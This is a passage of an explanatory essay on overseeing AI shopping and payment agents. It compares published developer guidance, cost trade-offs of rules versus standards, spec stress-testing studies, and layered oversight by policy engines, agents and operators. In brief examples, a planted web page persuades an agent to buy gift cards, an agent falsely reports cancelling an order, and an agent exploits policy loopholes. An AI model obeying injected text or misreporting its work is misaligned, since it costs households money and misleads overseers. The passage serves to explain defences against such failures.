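The shop would still have to take the operator's word for this unless someone independent could confirm it. A payment provider that ran the engine could confirm it for the spending limit, because the provider would see every payment made through it. Cranor makes a similar distinction for privacy between trusting companies to keep their promises and designing systems that prevent companies from misusing the data.

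Outside tests can cover card entries that no engine enforces. A tester could set up a fake shop, add a fee late in the checkout process and see whether the agent notices. The tester could also compare the agent's log with the payment provider's records. A purchase missing from the log would show that the log was incomplete. The operator shouldn't know which requests are tests, and the card should identify the version of the agent that the tester used. These tests only sample the agent's behaviour, but they provide evidence that doesn't come from the agent or its operator.

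False claims also need to be penalised. Suppose a false claim earns a company 10,000 dollars and regulators penalise one in every hundred of them. The penalty would have to exceed a million dollars to make lying unprofitable on average. Testing claims more often would allow a smaller penalty. Under P3P, browsers could block a company's cookies because of an accurate policy, and the company risked almost no penalty for publishing a false one.

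Penalties could also lead companies to write vaguer cards. An operator worried about fines might replace "asks before spending more than 100 dollars" with "spends responsibly", which is much harder to prove false. Regulators could prevent this by requiring particular fields with precise definitions, as a 1990 US law did for nutrition labels.

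## Prose guidance that relies on the agent's judgement

An entry like "spends responsibly" is nearly useless to a regulator, but an agent built on a language model can act on it. Before buying a 90-dollar toaster, for instance, the agent might point out that the old one only needs a new plug. The companies that build the models rely on this ability: they describe the behaviour they want in long documents in ordinary language and use them to train the model, or plan to. An operator can do something similar on a small scale by adding a page of guidance to the agent's instructions.

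### Where three developers draw the line

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models began as a list of principles. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a long text that also gives reasons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses this text to create synthetic examples for training Claude.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, except for a few "hard constraints" on what Claude must never do. One forbids meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be very costly, when the model's own judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate it. For example, if Claude weighed each request for help with a weapon on its merits, people would make up good reasons for their requests.

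For everything else, Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom an employer trusts to work without a checklist. But Anthropic doesn't trust Claude's ethics completely. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic gives safety priority over Claude's other ethical values, mainly because it worries that its attempt to teach good values will fail.

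OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around a chain of command that determines who may change an instruction. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority. OpenAI has the highest authority, followed by developers (the businesses and programmers who build on its models, including most operators) and then users. If a user wants help making a bomb, the model should follow OpenAI's safety rules. If a user asks the model to make fun of him, it should generally do so, because OpenAI's policy against abuse has lower authority than his request.

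Only a small set of OpenAI's rules are impossible to override. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Model Spec evolves into comprehensive framework for AI behavior*, they concern catastrophic risks, direct harm and the law. Most of the rest are defaults, which OpenAI uses to give users and developers as much freedom as it thinks is safe. An operator's instruction can override even a quite definite default. The model needs judgement mainly to follow the spirit of instructions as well as their letter, and to fill in details they leave out. OpenAI wants the model to control side effects carefully when it does this as an agent.

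Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its MAI models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) lists several firm rules that follow from this objective. A model must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. When it works on its own, it must have an agreed stopping condition and needs new authorisation to continue past it. Text from web pages, files, tools and other AI systems has no authority over it by default.

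The draft also requires a model to fail at its task if success would "meaningfully violate" the code. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects this to fears that AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. The rule makes the priority clear, but someone still has to judge which violations are meaningful. Microsoft has also asked the public about matters it hasn't settled, such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state.

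The developer's document outranks the instructions of an operator who builds on any of these models, though a household using the agent to buy a kettle will rarely notice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its aims. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators.

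### What it costs to decide in advance

Lawmakers face the same choice between firm rules and judgement. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers set a 55 mph speed limit before anyone drives, so it is a rule. A ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

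Rules cost more to write, since somebody has to investigate the cases beforehand. Standards cost more to apply, since drivers have to predict what a court will think and the court has to work it out each time. Lawmakers write a law once but people may apply it constantly, so rules tend to be better for things that happen often. For *n* decisions, a rule is cheaper when

*n* × (cost of applying the standard − cost of applying the rule) > cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard

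Suppose the bank's payments agent has to decide a million times whether a payee is new, and only once what to do when a customer's landlord dies and the landlord's daughter asks for the rent to go to her account. Assume for illustration that a rule costs 2,000 pounds to write and test, and a hundredth of a penny each time it is applied. A sentence of guidance costs 50 pounds to write, and a penny each time a language model applies it.

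| Number of decisions | Total cost with a rule | Total cost with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,000 | £50 |
| 1,000,000 | £2,100 | £10,050 |

The rule becomes cheaper after about 197,000 decisions. It makes sense for new payees, but not for the landlord's daughter.

Cheaper language models can make the standard less expensive than the rule. If a judgement costs a tenth of a penny, the standard costs 1,050 pounds for a million decisions, half as much as the rule. But models also make rules cheaper to draft, and mistakes can cost more than applying either the rule or the standard. If the model misjudges one payment in a thousand and each mistake costs 5 pounds to put right, the bank pays another 5,000 pounds. A rule can also lead to mistakes, but they recur in the same way, so the bank has a better chance of finding and correcting them.

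Choosing by frequency alone would also be wrong for bioweapons. Very few requests involve them, so a standard would take less work than a rule, but developers use firm rules because a single mistake could be disastrous.

Standards are also riskier when an agent applies them than when a court does. Courts publish their decisions, and a series of precedents can make a vague standard nearly as definite as a rule. An agent told to spend responsibly decides for itself what that means, usually without review, and may decide differently next time unless somebody records its interpretation.

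### What a reason adds

Prose can give the reason for an instruction, which helps when circumstances change. Suppose the household's operator writes down her preference for the shop down the road: "Buy there when prices are close, because the owner lets us pay late in a bad month." A rule could give that shop priority by its seller number. If the owner sold the shop to a chain that wanted payment at once, an agent following the rule would still favor it. An agent that had read her sentence could ask whether she still wanted to shop there, and might also suggest a baker who would let the household pay late.

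Anthropic argues for explaining its reasons to Claude because it wants the model to apply broad principles to new situations, where specific rules may work badly. *Constitutional AI Alignment* adds that a very capable model that understands the reasons should behave more predictably in unfamiliar situations and be less likely to change its mind when it reflects on its instructions. Both are arguments rather than experimental results, though the loopholes Claude found in the airline's policy disappeared once the policy stated its purpose.

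An operator can test whether a reason has any effect on an agent's behaviour. Baum and colleagues use a definition from the philosophy of human control, under which a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change its behaviour. If an assistant has been told to buy from a shop because it gives credit, the operator could give it the same shopping list twice, once with a message saying that the shop has new owners who don't give credit. If the assistant buys from the shop both times without comment, it is probably following the instruction and ignoring the reason.

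Passing that test wouldn't show that the assistant tracks her other reasons. She would have to vary each one separately, and she may have left some of them out of the prose.

### Three hundred thousand hard requests

Prose guidance also has gaps and contradictions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (October 2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for them. They paired values from a list of more than 3,000 that earlier research had found in conversations with Claude, and had language models write requests in which an answer couldn't fully serve both. For instance, a request for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions sets business success against fairness.

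Researchers generated more than 300,000 requests and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured or opposed each value, then measured the spread of the scores. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Ordinary users would see less disagreement, because the researchers designed these requests to be difficult. The models also came from companies with different guidance, so some of the disagreement doesn't indicate a flaw in any company's document. To address this, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common on requests that caused high disagreement. Disagreement therefore seems to be a useful sign of a problem in the document, even if it doesn't identify the cause.

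One cause was contradiction, such as between the Model Spec's instructions to assume that users had good intentions and to avoid helping with harm. Both apply to a request that is probably innocent but would be dangerous if it weren't. A policy engine would settle such a conflict the same way each time, using a combining algorithm that an auditor could look up. A model reading prose has to settle the conflict itself, and another model may settle it differently.

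The other main cause was ambiguity. When Zhang and colleagues used three models to judge whether answers complied with the Model Spec, their verdicts agreed only moderately, partly because the models interpreted the spec's wording differently.

Philosophy of Computing's *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers* finds a similar problem with "wellbeing" in Anthropic's document. Philosophers define wellbeing as pleasure, as getting what one wants, or as having certain things that are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. An assistant asked to look after a household's wellbeing might bring the ice cream someone ordered under the first two definitions and suggest fruit under the third. The article recommends choosing one definition or stating that several count. Otherwise the model could pick whichever one justifies what it was already going to do.

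The same prose can also have a different effect when an operator changes supplier. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models emotional depth, and models from OpenAI and xAI efficiency. Newer models have replaced all twelve models tested, so these particular tendencies may be gone, but an operator still can't assume that guidance will have the same effect on a new model.

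### How closely models follow the text

Even clear guidance helps only if the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its released models didn't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. It had already begun to measure how well they followed it, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*.

*SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in developers' published guidelines. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent between developers. The judges were language models, including the developers' own, so the figures depend partly on how those models interpreted the guidelines. The airline and medical tests showed that agents also break some of the rules in an operator's instructions.

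Microsoft doesn't yet use its draft code to train models. It calls the code a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its models perform today. It planned to publish a revised version near the end of 2026 to guide its work from 2027. The draft covers only Microsoft's MAI models, so a customer whose product runs on another company's model can't rely on it. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, and to test the parts that are specific enough, such as the stopping condition.

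Testing can reveal that an agent often breaks a rule, but showing that it rarely does takes many tests. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. An operator would need about 30,000 clean tests to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and even at that rate, a million decisions could include about 100 violations. The tests would also have to resemble the agent's real work.

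Shany considers Anthropic's document, with its definitions, examples and ranking of priorities, a real contribution to transparency, although he thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful. A customer can learn from the document what Anthropic wants and dispute it, but needs a record of a particular case to find out what Claude did.

### Rules outside the agent, reasons inside

An operator can use prose and a policy engine together. Several of Microsoft's firm rules would be more reliable if software outside the model enforced them. An operating system can end a task at its stopping condition and withhold access the agent doesn't need. A gate can hold any operation with lasting effects until a person has seen it. The ban on hiding information from auditors is harder to enforce this way because the engine can't determine what information the agent has, although auditors could check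 separate logs.

Baum and colleagues propose that an operator set a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts work. The agent plans and acts within this agenda. Afterwards, the operator inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda. The agenda therefore has to be in a form that the agent can use and the operator can check.

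On the household's card, an entry that follows this approach might have three parts.

| Part | Entry | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Deny `subscribe` | The policy engine |
| Reason | We don't want charges that recur without anyone noticing | The agent |
| Doubtful cases | Ask me | The agent |

If a planted instruction tells the agent to subscribe to something, the engine blocks the call, however the agent interprets the reason for the rule. If a shop calls its subscription tool "start_free_trial", the engine may allow the call, but an agent that has read the reason can notice the problem and ask. If the rule blocks a free stock alert, the agent can explain that the alert costs nothing and ask for an exception. The agent can't grant the exception itself, even if there is a clever argument that the operator would have wanted one.

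Baum and colleagues divide failures of this kind of oversight into four types: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Responsibility may lie in a different place for each type. The table applies these types to the household.

| Type of failure | Example | Policy engine | Agent that has read the prose | Operator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never wrote that money is short this month | Misses it | May ask, if it has seen her message about losing work | Sees it on the bank statement |
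| Translation | The price in the spending rule leaves out delivery | Misses it | May notice, because her sentence was about what she spends | Sees it on the bill |
| Compliance | A web page persuades the agent to buy gift cards | Stops it, if no rule permits gift cards | Has already been fooled | Finds out too late |
| Inspection | The agent reports that it cancelled an order when it didn't | Has no action to check | Is the source of the mistake | Misses it, unless she asks the shop |

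Each layer covers some gaps in the others, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose the engine misses 10 percent of bad actions, the agent 20 percent and the operator 50 percent. If their failures are independent, only 1 percent of bad actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5). If the agent and operator also miss everything the engine misses, 10 percent get through, the same as with the engine alone.

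Layers that share information tend to fail together. If the bank's records wrongly list a fraudster's account as a known payee, the engine applies the wrong rule, the agent sees no reason for concern, and the log looks normal. The same can happen if the operator uses the same language model as the agent and as the judge of whether a message contains private data, because the judge is likely to repeat the agent's misreading. A different model, or a record from the payment provider, would be more likely to catch the error.

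Baum and colleagues argue that the operator must answer for what the agent does even if she isn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. But some failures are hard for anyone to anticipate. Suppose a furniture seller asks for a photo of the living room to match the colour of a sofa, and the photo shows a letter from the hospital on the coffee table. The rules permit the message, and the agent decides that a picture of a room isn't private and sends it without noticing the letter. The operator sees "photo sent for colour match" in the log and doesn't notice the letter either.
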